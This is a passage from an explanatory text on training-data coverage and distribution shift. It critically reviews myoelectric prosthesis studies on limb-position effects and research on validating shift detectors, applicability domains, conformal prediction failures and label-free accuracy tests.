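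Muscles produce small voltages when they contract, and electrodes on the skin can record them as an electromyographic (EMG) signal. Someone who has lost a hand usually still has many of the forearm muscles that moved it, and can contract them as if to grip or open the hand. The artificial hand's controller cuts the signal into overlapping windows, often 200 milliseconds long, and computes features from each window. A classifier uses these features to choose a hand movement.

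Suppose an electrode gives four readings: 1, 3, −2 and −1. (A real window contains hundreds.) The mean absolute value, which reflects the strength of the contraction, is 7/4 = 1.75. The waveform length is the sum of the sizes of the changes from each reading to the next, 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. The signal also crosses zero once and changes direction twice. Controllers have used these four features since the early 1990s.

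The most common classifier is linear discriminant analysis. The user holds each movement for a few seconds, and the method calculates the average features for each movement and one covariance matrix shared by all movements. If every movement has the same number of examples, it then assigns each new window to the movement whose average is nearest in Mahalanobis distance.

Users often record training data with the arm in one comfortable position. When the arm moves, the signals change because of gravity, extra muscle activity and electrodes shifting over the muscles, according to *A multifaceted suite of metrics for comparative myoelectric prosthesis controller research*. For instance, the biceps helps turn the palm upwards, but it helps less as the elbow straightens, so a forearm muscle has to contribute more. *Current Trends and Confounding Factors in Myoelectric Control* estimates that accuracy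 falls by 12.8% on average when a controller trained in one arm position is used with natural variation in position.

*Resolving the Limb Position Effect in Myoelectric Pattern Recognition* (2011) proposed training the classifier on data from several limb positions, or measuring the position and giving it to the classifier. The first remedy adds missing examples and the second adds a missing covariate, so comparing how well they work helps diagnose the fault.

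### A forward model of the wrist

Many people who have lost fingers can still move their wrist, but moving it disturbs the muscle signals that control the artificial fingers. *Resolving the effect of wrist position on myoelectric pattern recognition control* (Adewuyi, Hargrove and Kuiken, 2017) studied this in six people without amputations and two with partial-hand amputations. In 13 wrist positions, participants made two kinds of grip, opened the hand and rested it. Nine electrodes on the forearm and four on the hand recorded the signals, and other sensors measured the wrist's three angles.

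The researchers built a forward model that predicts muscle-signal features from wrist position. Its inputs are the three angles, and its output is a feature's mean relative to its mean when the wrist is straight. They trained a separate small neural network for each combination of feature, electrode and hand movement. With ten features per electrode, 13 electrodes and four movements, they needed 520 networks for the means and another 520 for the variances.

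They then used the predicted means and variances to simulate features for all 13 positions. They trained a linear discriminant classifier on these features and tested it on real signals from every position. The table gives the results for participants without amputations.

| Muscles recorded | r² for the means | r² for the variances | Error after training with the wrist straight only | Reduction in error from simulated positions |
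|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm | 0.84 | 0.55 | 27% | 48% |
| Hand | 0.82 | 0.54 | 22% | 54% |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.55 | 15% | 74% |

For the two participants with amputations, r² was between 0.73 and 0.79 for the means and between 0.57 and 0.60 for the variances. Their errors fell by 44% to 66%.

The model therefore predicts wrist position's effect on a feature's average better than its effect on the feature's spread. The spread matters because it affects how much the feature's values for two movements overlap. Even so, with both sets of muscles, a classifier trained on simulated data did about as well as one trained on real data from every position. The difference was not statistically significant, although a study of six people could easily miss a small difference.

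The simulation also treated the features as independent, so it discarded their covariances within each movement. Adewuyi and colleagues acknowledge the loss and suggest that the large number of features may have made up for it.

In practice, a user would record all the positions once. To retrain the controller later, they would record only the straight-wrist position and let the model simulate the rest. That would work only if the relation between wrist angle and signal stayed the same from day to day, which the study couldn't test because it took place in a single session. The networks had learned from all 13 positions, so their r² values don't measure how well they would perform on a new position.

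Each of the three angles took five values, but participants changed only one angle at a time and kept the others near zero. They therefore covered only nine of the 25 combinations for any pair of angles, those in which at least one angle was zero. Two-way coverage, the software-testing measure described earlier, is 27 out of 75 across the three pairs, or 36%. Someone pouring from a jug may bend and turn the wrist together, and the experiment does not show whether the model would be right then.

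### Missing examples or a missing covariate

A controller trained with the wrist straight could fail in other wrist positions for two reasons. First, the training data may lack signals like those a bent wrist produces. Second, the same signal may correspond to a grip in one position and an open hand in another. More examples can't fully resolve the second problem, because the classifier needs information about the wrist's position.

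The figures from Adewuyi and colleagues allow a rough split between these explanations, although the researchers did not set out to separate them. With both sets of muscles, training on all the positions reduced the error from 15% to about 4%, even though the classifier still wasn't given the position. Most of the error therefore seems to have come from missing examples. When the linear discriminant classifier was given the wrist angles as well, its remaining error fell by only 8%.

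Position information helped more with fewer electrodes. The same classifier's error fell by 14% with forearm muscles alone and by 19% with hand muscles alone. A second set of muscles may partly reveal the wrist's position, much as an extra sensor did in the omitted-variable example. This matters for people with injured hand muscles, who may have only forearm signals to use.

The results also weakly suggest that some labels were contradictory. With hand muscles alone, the average error for participants without amputations was 5.3% when training used the best six positions and 6% when it used all 13. Adewuyi and colleagues think that examples from some positions contradicted examples from others, which a missing covariate would produce. But for each person they chose the set of six with the lowest error from 1,716 possible sets, whereas there is only one set of 13. That selection could produce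 a difference this small by chance.

Another result suggests that the missing covariate was a minor problem. Thirteen separate classifiers, one for each position, did not significantly outperform a single classifier trained on data from all the positions. However, each separate classifier had less training data, which could have cancelled out some of the benefit of knowing the position.

### Signs of an interaction

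Adding position as an input may not help a linear classifier, even when position affects the muscle signals. Suppose that with the wrist straight, one electrode's signal has an amplitude of 10 for a grip and 6 for an open hand. With the wrist bent, it is 8 for a grip and 12 for an open hand. A linear classifier given the wrist angle can raise or lower its cut-off as the wrist bends, but it can't switch from treating high amplitudes as grips to treating low ones as grips, as a nonlinear network can.

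This may be why the nonlinear network in the wrist study benefited most from position data. Its error fell by 43% with forearm muscles, 48% with hand muscles and 30% with both, while errors for the other three classifiers fell by between 3% and 26%. We'd expect this pattern if wrist position changed what the signals meant instead of just shifting them by a fixed amount.

It is not proof, though. The difference in benefit could be due to chance, because the study's analysis of variance found no significant interaction between classifier type and the use of position data. Quadratic discriminant analysis, one of the other three classifiers, also allows curved boundaries but benefited little. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest it had too many parameters for the amount of data. They also didn't compare their forward model with a linear one, so its r² of about 0.8 is not evidence that the effect of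 wrist angle is curved.

### Elbow angle, hand height and the prosthesis

Beaulieu, Masters and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-position Training Improves Robustness of Pattern Recognition and Reduces Limb-Position Effect*, used motion sensors to measure elbow angle, hand height and forearm angle in ten able-bodied people and two people with amputations below the elbow. Elbow angle had the strongest effect on the muscle signals, which also consistently increased with hand height.

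These covariates are easily collinear. If the upper arm hangs straight down, the elbow angle determines the height of the hand, so no analysis could separate their effects. To separate them, participants have to move the shoulder too, which training in random positions would encourage. The ranking of elbow angle above hand height therefore depends on how widely the positions varied.

For able-bodied participants, the error was 17.2% after training in one position and 10.3% after training in random positions. Classifiers that used the measured covariates also did better than single-position training, but training in random positions gave the lowest error. This agrees with the wrist study, where adding examples helped the linear classifier more than adding the covariate did.

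The two participants with amputations benefited more, with error falling from 32.08% to 7.14% after five training repetitions. The exact size of the benefit is unclear, because elsewhere the paper's abstract gives their single-position errors as 39.22% and 32.18%, which don't average to 32.08%. The benefit was also significantly larger when they wore their prostheses. That could mean that weight and position interact, but putting on a prosthesis also changes what presses on the skin and electrodes.

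How many positions to include is still uncertain. Adewuyi and colleagues saw little improvement beyond about six wrist positions and concluded that the number mattered more than which ones were chosen. *Current Trends and Confounding Factors in Myoelectric Control* finds that four arm positions may be enough, but that training must include the forearm with the palm up, down and in between, so the choice does matter for forearm rotation.

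### Movement and load that changed together

The virtual-reality experiment in Teh's dissertation varied arm position and load separately, so it could test directly for an interaction between them. Fourteen people with intact limbs and six with major arm amputations wore a headset and used their muscle signals to move a virtual hand into a target posture, with 20 seconds for each attempt. They did this in 12 combinations of four arm positions and three weights (0, 400 and 600 grams).

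Each participant trained the controller in two ways. In static training, they kept the elbow bent by their side and carried no weight. In dynamic training, they moved the arm around the workspace while carrying 400 grams, about the weight of a light powered hand.

After static training, arm position significantly affected control in both groups, although the participants with amputations could still complete the tasks adequately in every position. Heavier weights also made control worse. The effect of position did not grow with weight, although Teh had predicted it would, which is evidence against a strong interaction between the two. It also makes weight a less likely explanation for the larger benefit when Beaulieu and colleagues' participants wore their prostheses.

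Dynamic training reduced the effect of position in people with intact limbs. In people with amputations, it removed that effect on three of the four performance measures. It did not reduce the effect of load in either group.

This experiment can't show why dynamic training helped, because it included both movement and added weight, while static training included neither. The improvement could have come from the variety of positions, the movement itself or the weight. Testing static training with the weight and dynamic training without it would help to separate these effects. Given the other studies, the variety of positions seems the most likely explanation.

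A simpler explanation for the failure with load may be that the weight used in dynamic training was always 400 grams. Like the camera height in the earlier example, load was recorded but never varied, so the classifier had no examples of how the signals change with weight. Teh did not test this explanation. Researchers could test it by varying the weight during training, but heavier weights might also make it harder to hold the arm steady, which better training data wouldn't fix.

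Teh also concludes that results from people with intact limbs may not apply to people with amputations. There is a good anatomical reason to expect this, since after an amputation below the elbow the forearm muscles no longer attach to the wrist, so they don't have to hold up a hand. But some of the difference between the groups may come from an easier task, because four of the six participants with amputations used a controller with only two pairs of movements, while everyone with intact limbs had three.

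### Training with the user in control

In ordinary laboratory training, known as screen-guided training, a picture shows the user which movement to make and a progress bar shows how long to hold it. The user doesn't see how the classifier responds. In real use, when the hand moves the wrong way, the user sees it and adjusts their muscles, which changes the next signal. The inputs in deployment therefore depend partly on the classifier's mistakes, and training without feedback leaves out the signals people produce when correcting those mistakes.

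*Adapting myoelectric control in real-time using a virtual environment* (Woodward and Hargrove, 2019) compared controllers trained while the arm moved with controllers trained while it was still. In people without amputations, the controllers trained with movement performed significantly better. Adapting the controller during a virtual game also improved real-time control.

Nawfel and colleagues tested the effect of feedback more directly. Twelve able-bodied people tried screen-guided training and four alternatives, on different days and in random order. Two of the alternatives showed them how closely their signals matched those from earlier attempts or how distinct their movements were from one another. In the other two, they steered a cursor to targets. The cursor moved at a constant speed in one and at a speed that depended on the strength of the contraction in the other. After each kind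 of training, they used their muscle signals to reach 64 targets on a screen.

On the usual measures, the steering data, which included starts, stops and corrections, were worse than the screen-guided data, with significantly lower classification accuracy and movements that were harder to tell apart. But neither steering method led to significantly better or worse control than screen-guided training.

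The researchers also calculated 33 measures of the training data, mostly describing the size, shape and overlap of the clusters of features for each movement. They predicted how well each person would do on the targets from up to three measures at a time, using a model fitted to the other 11 people. The table shows how much of the variation between people the best three measures explained. The screen-guided figures are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

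| Outcome | From screen-guided data | From the best alternative | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (target difficulty divided by time taken) | About 55% | 83% | Feedback on how distinct the movements were |
| Path efficiency (how direct the route was) | About 49% | 91% | Steering with varying speed |
| Overshoot | About 11% | 92% | Steering with constant speed |

Nawfel and colleagues take this as evidence that screen-guided data may represent real use less well. Their argument is plausible, especially for overshoot, because someone who has never steered a cursor has had no chance to overshoot. But they infer how representative the data are from how well the data predict performance, rather than directly comparing the training signals with the signals people produced while reaching for targets.

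The percentages are probably too high as well. There are 5,456 ways to choose three measures from 33, and the study had only 12 people. Nawfel and colleagues narrowed the choice by cross-validation, but they had no separate group to test the final predictions on, and they warn that the figures may be inflated. The best measures also differed between outcomes. For example, larger clouds of features predicted lower throughput, but a different set of measures best predicted overshoot.

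Classification accuracy on the training data predicted usability poorly after every kind of training. None of the 33 measures checks coverage in the sense used here, because they describe only the training data and don't compare it with live signals.

### Does offline accuracy predict usability?

Researchers in this field call accuracy on recorded signals "offline" and performance with a user in control "online". They disagree about how closely the two are related, which matters because most studies of arm position have used offline tests, which are easy to run.

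Several studies report that offline scores are only weakly related to online control. *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change* describes a comparison of three algorithms in which offline and online scores had little correlation. All participants generally achieved good online control, even though some had offline scores below 40%. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* also finds only a weak relation between offline accuracy and throughput, and advises against using offline accuracy to choose an algorithm.

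*The Need to Work Arm in Arm* adds that people may complete up to 30% fewer tasks than classification accuracy would suggest. 95% accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean 95% success, but accuracy could still predict how many tasks people complete. If every user's completion rate were exactly 30 points below their accuracy, accuracy would predict it perfectly.

However, Adewuyi and colleagues cite studies that found significant correlations between offline error and real-time control. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* describes an experiment by Hinson and colleagues, who deliberately built models with offline R² values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Models with better offline scores also gave better online control, at least when the scores differed this much. Hinson attributes the weaker relations in other studies to problems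 with how those studies ran their experiments.

In *Control within a virtual environment is correlated to functional outcomes*, Hargrove, Miller and colleagues (2018) tested nine people with above-elbow amputations before and after they used a physical prosthesis at home for six weeks. The time they took to complete a virtual task correlated strongly with their scores on four physical tests (0.82 to 0.87 in magnitude). Classification error correlated significantly with only one physical test, in which people move clothespins. With nine people, though, a correlation must be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so classification error could still be moderately related to the other tests.

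Separability measures how far apart the movements lie in feature space. *Classification complexity in myoelectric pattern recognition* (Nilsson, Håkansson and Ortiz-Catalan, 2017) reports correlations of up to 0.98 between separability and offline accuracy, in recordings of able-bodied people who sat with the elbow bent and the forearm supported. A measure that predicts accuracy almost perfectly under those conditions may still fail to predict errors when the arm is outstretched.

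Much of the disagreement may come from the range of controllers each study compared. A controller with an offline score of 0.8 is likely to beat one with 0.4, but differences in how people learn and correct mistakes can easily hide a gap between 94% and 96%. *Human-in-the-Loop Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Control of an Arm-Support Robot to Improve Reaching* points out, for example, that stroke survivors, whose muscles may contract together involuntarily, may find it harder to adjust their signals.

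The pattern of errors matters too. Suppose a controller with 90% offline accuracy chooses a movement every 25 milliseconds and needs 40 net steps to close the hand. If its errors are random and each opens the hand by one step, it gains 0.8 steps per choice on average. The hand then closes in 1.25 seconds instead of 1, and the user may barely notice. If the errors all occur when the arm is overhead, the user can't take a cup from a high shelf.

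Offline tests can also exaggerate a coverage problem. Beaulieu and colleagues call the single-position classifiers for their two participants with amputations unusable because their error rates exceeded 30%. Yet Teh's six participants with amputations completed real-time tasks adequately in positions absent from training. The studies don't contradict each other, since the people, movements and positions differed, but a high offline error in a new position doesn't prove that the user will fail there.

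Developers can therefore use offline accuracy to reject a very bad controller. But to choose between two good controllers, or to decide whether someone can use an artificial hand at home, they need tests in which the user controls the hand while their arm is in the positions that daily life requires.

### Changing the user or adding more users

All these remedies require the user to record more data or wear more sensors. *Reducing Motor Variability Enhances Myoelectric Control Robustness Across Untrained Limb Positions* (Stuttaford, Dyson and colleagues, 2024) reports that control in new arm positions improves when people use their muscles more consistently. If a person learns to produce the same signal in every arm position, the deployment inputs become closer to the training data, so the developers don't have to extend the data to cover them.

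A different approach is to train one model on recordings from hundreds of people, so that a new user needn't record anything. *Big data in myoelectric control* does this and reports about 93% accuracy for six gestures on people who weren't in the training data. Testing on new people is much harder than testing on random held-out windows from the people used in training, so this is good evidence that the model can handle differences between people like those in its data.

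But recording more people doesn't automatically cover more conditions. If everyone recorded their gestures with the elbow bent and no weight, even a thousand people would supply no examples of a loaded, outstretched arm. Recordings from people with intact limbs also may not cover someone with an amputation. Even other people with amputations may be poor substitutes, because, as Adewuyi and colleagues note, where tendons attach after a partial-hand amputation depends on each person's surgery.

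The 93% also comes from offline tests of discrete gestures, not from prosthesis use. In these tests, the model recognises a whole movement as one event, such as a command to a computer. A prosthetic hand holding a cup has to keep its grip while the arm moves, so its controller must make the right choice many times a second. *Big data in myoelectric control* says offline accuracy is likely to predict online performance better for discrete gestures than for continuous control, which it says still benefits greatly from signals recorded with the user in the loop.

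## How coverage checks are validated

Suppose the developers of the crossing camera conclude that their classifier fails at dusk because its training pictures showed no lit street lamps. They are making three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Detection: the live pictures differ from the training pictures.
- Prediction: the classifier makes more mistakes on the pictures that differ.
- Cause: the lamps are responsible for the extra mistakes.

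A coverage check can correctly detect that inputs differ from the training data but wrongly predict that the difference will cause harm, as with the dry July. Even when the detection and the prediction are both correct, developers can misidentify the cause, for example by blaming the lamps for mistakes that come from low light.

### Detecting a difference

To test detection, developers can take data that the coverage check should pass, change them in a known way, such as darkening half the pictures, and count how often the check raises an alarm. Repeating this with smaller changes shows how large a change must be for the check to detect it reliably.

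Researchers validating a coverage check also need controls. When they compare two random samples from the same source, a test at the 5% level should raise an alarm about 5% of the time. They should also test real but harmless changes, because a check can be very sensitive to change and still be useless as a warning. Suppose they prepare 200 batches of pictures, 40 with changes that hurt the classifier and 160 with harmless changes, and the check raises an alarm for 36 of the 40 and 144 of the 160. It has detected 90% of the changes, but only 36 of its 180 alarms, or 20%, are for harmful changes. Since 20% of all the batches had harmful changes, an alarm in this example doesn't help researchers tell whether a change is harmful.

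Chemists and materials scientists call the region of inputs where a model is trustworthy its applicability domain. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, measure how far an input lies from the training data with the kernel density estimate described earlier. Their dissimilarity score is

d = 1 − (density at the input) / (highest density at any training example).

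The score d is 0 where the training data are densest. The bump on each training example has a limited width, so d is exactly 1 for any input that no bump reaches.

One detection test used materials that a chemist would consider foreign to the training data. When two collections of steels served as training data, the score d separated the steels almost perfectly from 15 other alloys, most of them based on copper or aluminium, with F1 values of 0.99 and 1.00. F1 combines precision (here, the share of accepted materials that are familiar) with recall (the share of familiar materials that the check accepts), and its maximum is 1.

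Telling copper from steel is an easy test, though. With data on how impurities move through metals, F1 was only 0.71, partly because the lanthanides, which Schultz and colleagues had labelled as foreign, scored closer to the training data than they expected. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted materials familiar would have rejected 80% of the familiar ones.

SWIF(r), a classifier that geneticists use to look for natural selection in the genome, gives each input a reliability score. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes, so it can assign a high probability to a class even when the input resembles nothing in training. Suppose an input has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰ under class A and 10⁻²² under class B. If the classes are equally common, the classifier gives A a probability of 99%, although the input fits neither class. The reliability score is the base-10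 logarithm of the larger likelihood, which is −20 here. If familiar inputs scored around −3, this one would stand out.

In one test, SWIF(r) was trained on two varieties of wheat seed and tested on three, which left a known gap in its training data. Whichever variety was left out scored significantly lower on the coverage check than the other two, even when it was the one whose measurements mostly lay between theirs. SWIF(r) still tended to give the unfamiliar seeds a probability above 90% of belonging to one of the varieties in its training data. In the control, where SWIF(r) was trained on all three varieties, none scored significantly lower than the others.

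### Predicting error

To test whether a coverage check predicts errors, developers can hold out whole conditions from training and score each one without using its labels. They can then use the labels to see whether the model makes more errors in conditions with worse scores. The held-out conditions should range from familiar to very strange, because if they all get the same score, the test can't show whether scores track errors.

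Schultz and colleagues tested d on four collections of materials measurements and one synthetic dataset, using four kinds of model. They grouped each dataset into two or three clusters of similar examples, trained on all but one cluster and predicted the one left out. They also used ordinary random splits, which supplied held-out examples similar to the training data. They then sorted all the held-out examples by d into ten bins and divided each bin's typical error by the standard deviation of the training answers. Always predicting the average would give a result of about 1.

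Errors generally rose with d. In 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, a threshold on d perfectly separated the bins where the model beat the average from those where it didn't. This result overstates the method's performance because Schultz and colleagues chose each threshold using the same ten bins they scored it on. They acknowledge that this can overfit and that the results depend on the number of bins.

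For single predictions, F1 was between 0.65 and 0.95, but F1 can greatly overstate how well the check works. In seven of the 20 combinations, precision and recall matched those of a rule that accepts every prediction, to two decimal places. For example, 62% of one model's predictions for superconductors were good enough to count as inside the domain. Accepting every prediction gives a precision of 62%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.77, which is the reported result. The score still contained some information in that case, since precision averaged over all thresholds was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for accepting every prediction.

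Schultz and colleagues describe four cases in which their method can fail:

- The features don't determine the answer. When they shuffled the answers, the model did worse than the average at every distance, so no threshold helped.
- The model's own estimates of its uncertainty are poor everywhere, so distance can't separate reliable estimates from unreliable ones.
- The held-out clusters are too similar to the rest of the data. With synthetic data that had no natural gaps, leaving out a cluster didn't produce inputs that were strange enough to set a threshold.
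- There are too many features for a good density estimate. F1 was about 0.09 lower with larger sets of up to 1,000 features than with 25 or 50, although they never saw the method break down completely.

The problem with similar clusters is the easiest to overlook. If the developers at the crossing held out every picture taken on a Tuesday, they would be holding out a whole condition, but they would learn nothing about how the model performs at dusk, because Tuesday's pictures resemble those from other days.

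### Nearly the same shift, very different failures

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on distance. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible answers instead of one. It uses a labelled calibration sample to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time. This works if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. In Lee's study, "failure" means that the sets contain the right answer less often than intended (a loss of interval coverage), not that the model becomes less accurate.

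Lee used supply-chain records to predict eight attributes of an order or an item in it, such as its payment terms. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July 2020, and tested them on records from later in the COVID-19 pandemic. Average losses over 50 training runs ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a classifier test and the population stability index, which lenders use to monitor changes in their data, detected a shift in all eight tasks. The classifier distinguished old records from new ones more than 99.9% of the time. But these measures had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of interval coverage.

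Lee proposed measuring how heavily the model relies on one feature. A method called SHAP divides each prediction into contributions from the features, and then

concentration = (average size of the largest feature's contribution) / (sum of the average sizes for all features).

Concentration had a rank correlation of 0.833 with the loss over the eight tasks, and 0.853 over 16 tasks after Lee added eight outside datasets. Lee explains this with an idealised model in which

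probability of the right answer = C × (probability based on the main feature) + (1 − C) × (probability based on the rest),

where C is the concentration. Suppose a shift makes the main feature point to the wrong answer, so its part falls to zero, while the other features still give the right answer a probability of 0.8. With C = 0.2, the model gives the right answer 0.64, but with C = 0.6 it gives only 0.32. SHAP doesn't divide probabilities in quite this way, so the formula explains the direction of the effect and not its size.

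The table shows Lee's eight tasks. The second column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic averaged over the inputs, which measures how far they shifted. The main model is the boosted trees, built with LightGBM.

| Predicted quantity | Shift in inputs | Boosted trees: concentration | Boosted trees: points lost | Neural network: concentration | Neural network: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
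| Payment terms (order) | 0.50 | 54.2% | 77.1 | 28.0% | 60.6 |
| Shipping conditions (order) | 0.50 | 50.7% | 71.6 | 53.1% | 67.1 |
| Shipping point (item) | 0.86 | 48.8% | 18.5 | 77.2% | 82.3 |
| Sales group (order) | 0.50 | 47.3% | 71.2 | 27.5% | 78.4 |
| Sales office (order) | 0.50 | 42.6% | 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms (item) | 0.86 | 28.9% | 11.3 | 31.0% | 24.1 |
| Plant (item) | 0.86 | 23.9% | 10.6 | 28.2% | 26.7 |
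| Delivery terms (order) | 0.50 | 23.7% | 8.5 | 30.3% | 42.3 |

The shift column has only two values because Lee lists one set of inputs for all five order tasks and another for all three item tasks. A measure based only on inputs could hardly differ between tasks in the same group, so it had almost no chance of ranking them. The column's rank correlation with the boosted trees' losses is −0.17.

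Lee's result convincingly shows that nobody can predict the damage from a shift by looking at the inputs alone, without knowing how the model uses them. Nearly the same shift lowered one model's score by 77 points and another's by almost nothing. This doesn't contradict Schultz and colleagues, who tested whether a given model does worse on inputs further from its training data, while Lee tested which of several models' performance would drop most under a similar shift.

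The comparison between 0.19 and 0.853 is also less fair than it looks, because the first figure comes from eight tasks and the second from 16. Four of the eight added datasets were controls with no real shift. Coverage correctly held up in all four, but a shift detector would presumably have got those right too. All four models had concentrations below 31%, so these controls don't test whether high concentration raises false alarms without a shift.

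In another of Lee's controls, models were trained on 2018 records, calibrated on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half, and no task lost more than 2 points. Lee doesn't report whether those models were as concentrated as the later ones. If they were, concentration measures how vulnerable a model is, not whether anything has gone wrong, and developers would still need a separate check for shift.

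Lee acknowledges most of the other limits. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.30 to 1.00 with eight tasks and 0.50 to 0.96 with 16. Lee tried five versions of the measure on the eight tasks, and correcting for this gave a p-value of 0.050. Tasks with more possible answers also tended to lose more. When Lee allowed for this, the correlation over eight tasks fell to 0.63 and was no longer significant, but over 16 tasks it was 0.77 and significant.

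Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable if its concentration is above 40%, but calls this threshold exploratory. It comes from a gap in the same eight tasks. Models lost more than 15 points on only two of the outside datasets, and the threshold flagged one of the two. Over all 16 tasks, it flagged six models, five of which had lost more than 15 points on average. One of those five, the model for shipping points, had a high average because of a few bad training runs, and its median loss was only 1.2 points. Judged by median loss, the threshold was right about four of the six.

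The measure also works less well for other kinds of model. The correlation over the eight tasks was 0.43 for a neural network and 0.30 for a random forest, and neither was significant. The neural network lost 61 points on payment terms and 78 on sales groups, even though its concentration for both was about 28%, well below the threshold. CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, lost only 1.1 points on shipping conditions, although its concentration was 53.7%.

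In the three tasks where the boosted trees lost more than 70 points of interval coverage, their accuracy rose by 1 to 12 points. Lee's study therefore provides evidence about prediction sets that stop containing the right answer, but little about whether distance or concentration predicts ordinary mistakes.

### Testing for lost accuracy without labels

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tries to test directly whether a classifier is less accurate on a user's unlabelled data than on labelled test data, without measuring how far the user's data are from the training data.

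The filter computes 12 numbers from the classifier's output for each input, such as its highest class probability. A logistic regression fitted to a separate labelled sample uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the classifier is right. The filter then compares the average estimate on the test data with the average on the user's data.

The filter's null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m, whereas the null hypothesis in most statistical tests is that nothing has changed. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data provide strong evidence against its null hypothesis, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A small sample therefore leads to "inconclusive" rather than false reassurance, an advantage over the shift tests described earlier.

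The guarantee is that the filter will wrongly return "suitable" at most 5% of the time (or whatever rate the user chooses). It assumes independent, normally distributed samples. It also requires the user to know how far the logistic regression overestimates accuracy on each dataset, and to correct the margin:

corrected margin = m + (overestimate on test data) − (overestimate on user data).

Suppose accuracy on the test data is 90%, the regression estimates it correctly, and the user will accept a fall of 3 points. On the user's data, the regression estimates 89%, but true accuracy is 80%. Without a correction, the limit is 87%, and the estimate is above it, so with enough data the filter returns "suitable". The corrected margin is 3 + 0 − 9 = −6 points, which raises the limit to 96%, and the filter correctly returns "inconclusive".

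Nobody can find the 9 points without labels from the user's data, and anyone with those labels could estimate accuracy directly. Pouget and colleagues suggest occasionally labelling a small sample and using it to correct the margin. This could reduce the labelling needed, provided the overestimate stays about the same between samples. They acknowledge that there is no guarantee without such labels, as expected from the general limit on unlabelled data.

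The experiments left out the correction and set m to zero. On satellite images from new periods and regions, the filter wrongly passed the classifier in 1.8% of the trials in which accuracy had fallen. Accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 satellite trials, and the filter didn't pass the classifier in any of those. On microscope images of cells from new batches, it wrongly passed the classifier in 3.1% of the trials in which accuracy had fallen, with an upper confidence limit of about 12%.

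The 29,000 trials are good evidence for the prediction claim on these kinds of data, but weaker evidence than 29,000 independent trials would be, because they reuse 46 sets of user data and three training runs of one classifier in different combinations. The experiments also omitted the correction, so they show only that the regression's errors happened to be small on these datasets, not that the guarantee will hold on others.

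The filter also tests only average accuracy, so it could pass a classifier that fails completely on a small group. Pouget and colleagues designed it for covariate shift and say it doesn't handle label shift. It wouldn't have helped with Lee's problem either. Accuracy rose in the three worst tasks, so the filter could have correctly passed all three models while their prediction sets were failing.

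### Confirming the cause

Developers can test a diagnosis that names a missing covariate by adding training data that vary that covariate. If the diagnosis is right, the failure should shrink, and it should shrink more than if they had added the same number of ordinary examples. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether the new examples helped because they varied the covariate or because they made the training set larger.

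Suppose the classifier at the crossing gets 60% of new evening pictures wrong. The developers train three new versions, each with 300 extra pictures, and test them on evening pictures that were not in any version's training data.

| Extra training pictures | Error on new evening pictures |
|---|---|
| 300 in daylight | 57% |
| 300 at dusk, lamps off | 25% |
| 300 at dusk, lamps on | 22% |

The dusk pictures help far more than the daylight ones, so the gap at dusk was real and harmful. But dusk pictures without lamps produce most of the improvement, so the developers who blamed the lamps were mostly wrong about the cause, though they were right about detection and prediction.

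A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is right, for example if the model also needs the covariate as an input. A repair can also succeed for the wrong reason if the added examples differ from the old ones in more than one way. For example, people trained an artificial hand with movement and added weight at the same time.

In Lee's study, retraining every quarter on newer records partly restored interval coverage, raising it by 18.9 points for shipping conditions, 15.5 for payment terms and 2.2 for sales groups. None of these gains was significant after correction for testing three tasks. Even a significant gain wouldn't show that reliance on one feature caused the losses, because newer records differ from old ones in many ways.

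For shipping conditions and sales groups, the main feature was the order's document number, and very few numbers from the training period appeared again in the test period. But document numbers were presumably just as new in 2019, when losses were tiny, so unfamiliar numbers can't be the whole cause unless the 2019 models relied on something else. Training the same models without the document number would test this more directly.

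SWIF(r)'s developers trained it to recognise high blood sugar from 22 health measurements of people with European ancestry, then applied it to people with African ancestry. Reliability scores were lower on average, and SWIF(r) classified too many people as normal. The obvious explanation was that the training data lacked people with African ancestry, so the developers trained SWIF(r) on both groups. It then did only slightly better for people with African ancestry and worse for people with European ancestry.

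They suggest that the best indicators of high blood sugar may differ between the groups. If so, the relation between input and answer changes from group to group, and more examples can't fix that unless the model can also tell the groups apart. Here the check was right about detection and prediction, and the result of the repair was a useful sign that a lack of data wasn't the whole cause.

### Was distance to blame in the microbiome study?

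DNA sequencing can measure what share of a stool sample's microbes belongs to each species or group, but not the total number of microbes. Other researchers had published machine-learning models that predict the total from the shares. *Uncertainty Modeling Outperforms Machine Learning for Microbiome Data Analysis* (Konnaris, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on 34 datasets from 31 outside studies.

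On the original held-out data, R² was about 0.3. On the outside datasets, it averaged −0.04 and was negative in more than half, so the models often did worse than always predicting the average. Results were just as poor on the 13 datasets from the human gut, the source of the training samples.

Konnaris and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to covariate shift, based on several kinds of evidence. On a map that places similar samples close together, the studies on which the models did well lay closer to the training cohort. The models did significantly better on six datasets from studies that shared a first or senior author with the training cohort than on 23 that didn't. No outside study contained all the microbe groups that the models use as inputs. The models treated missing groups as zeros, and in some studies these made up more than 80% of the inputs.

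The zeros are a convincing explanation for one symptom, which is that the models gave the same prediction for a large share of the samples in many datasets. How often this happened correlated strongly with the share of expected microbes that the study contained.

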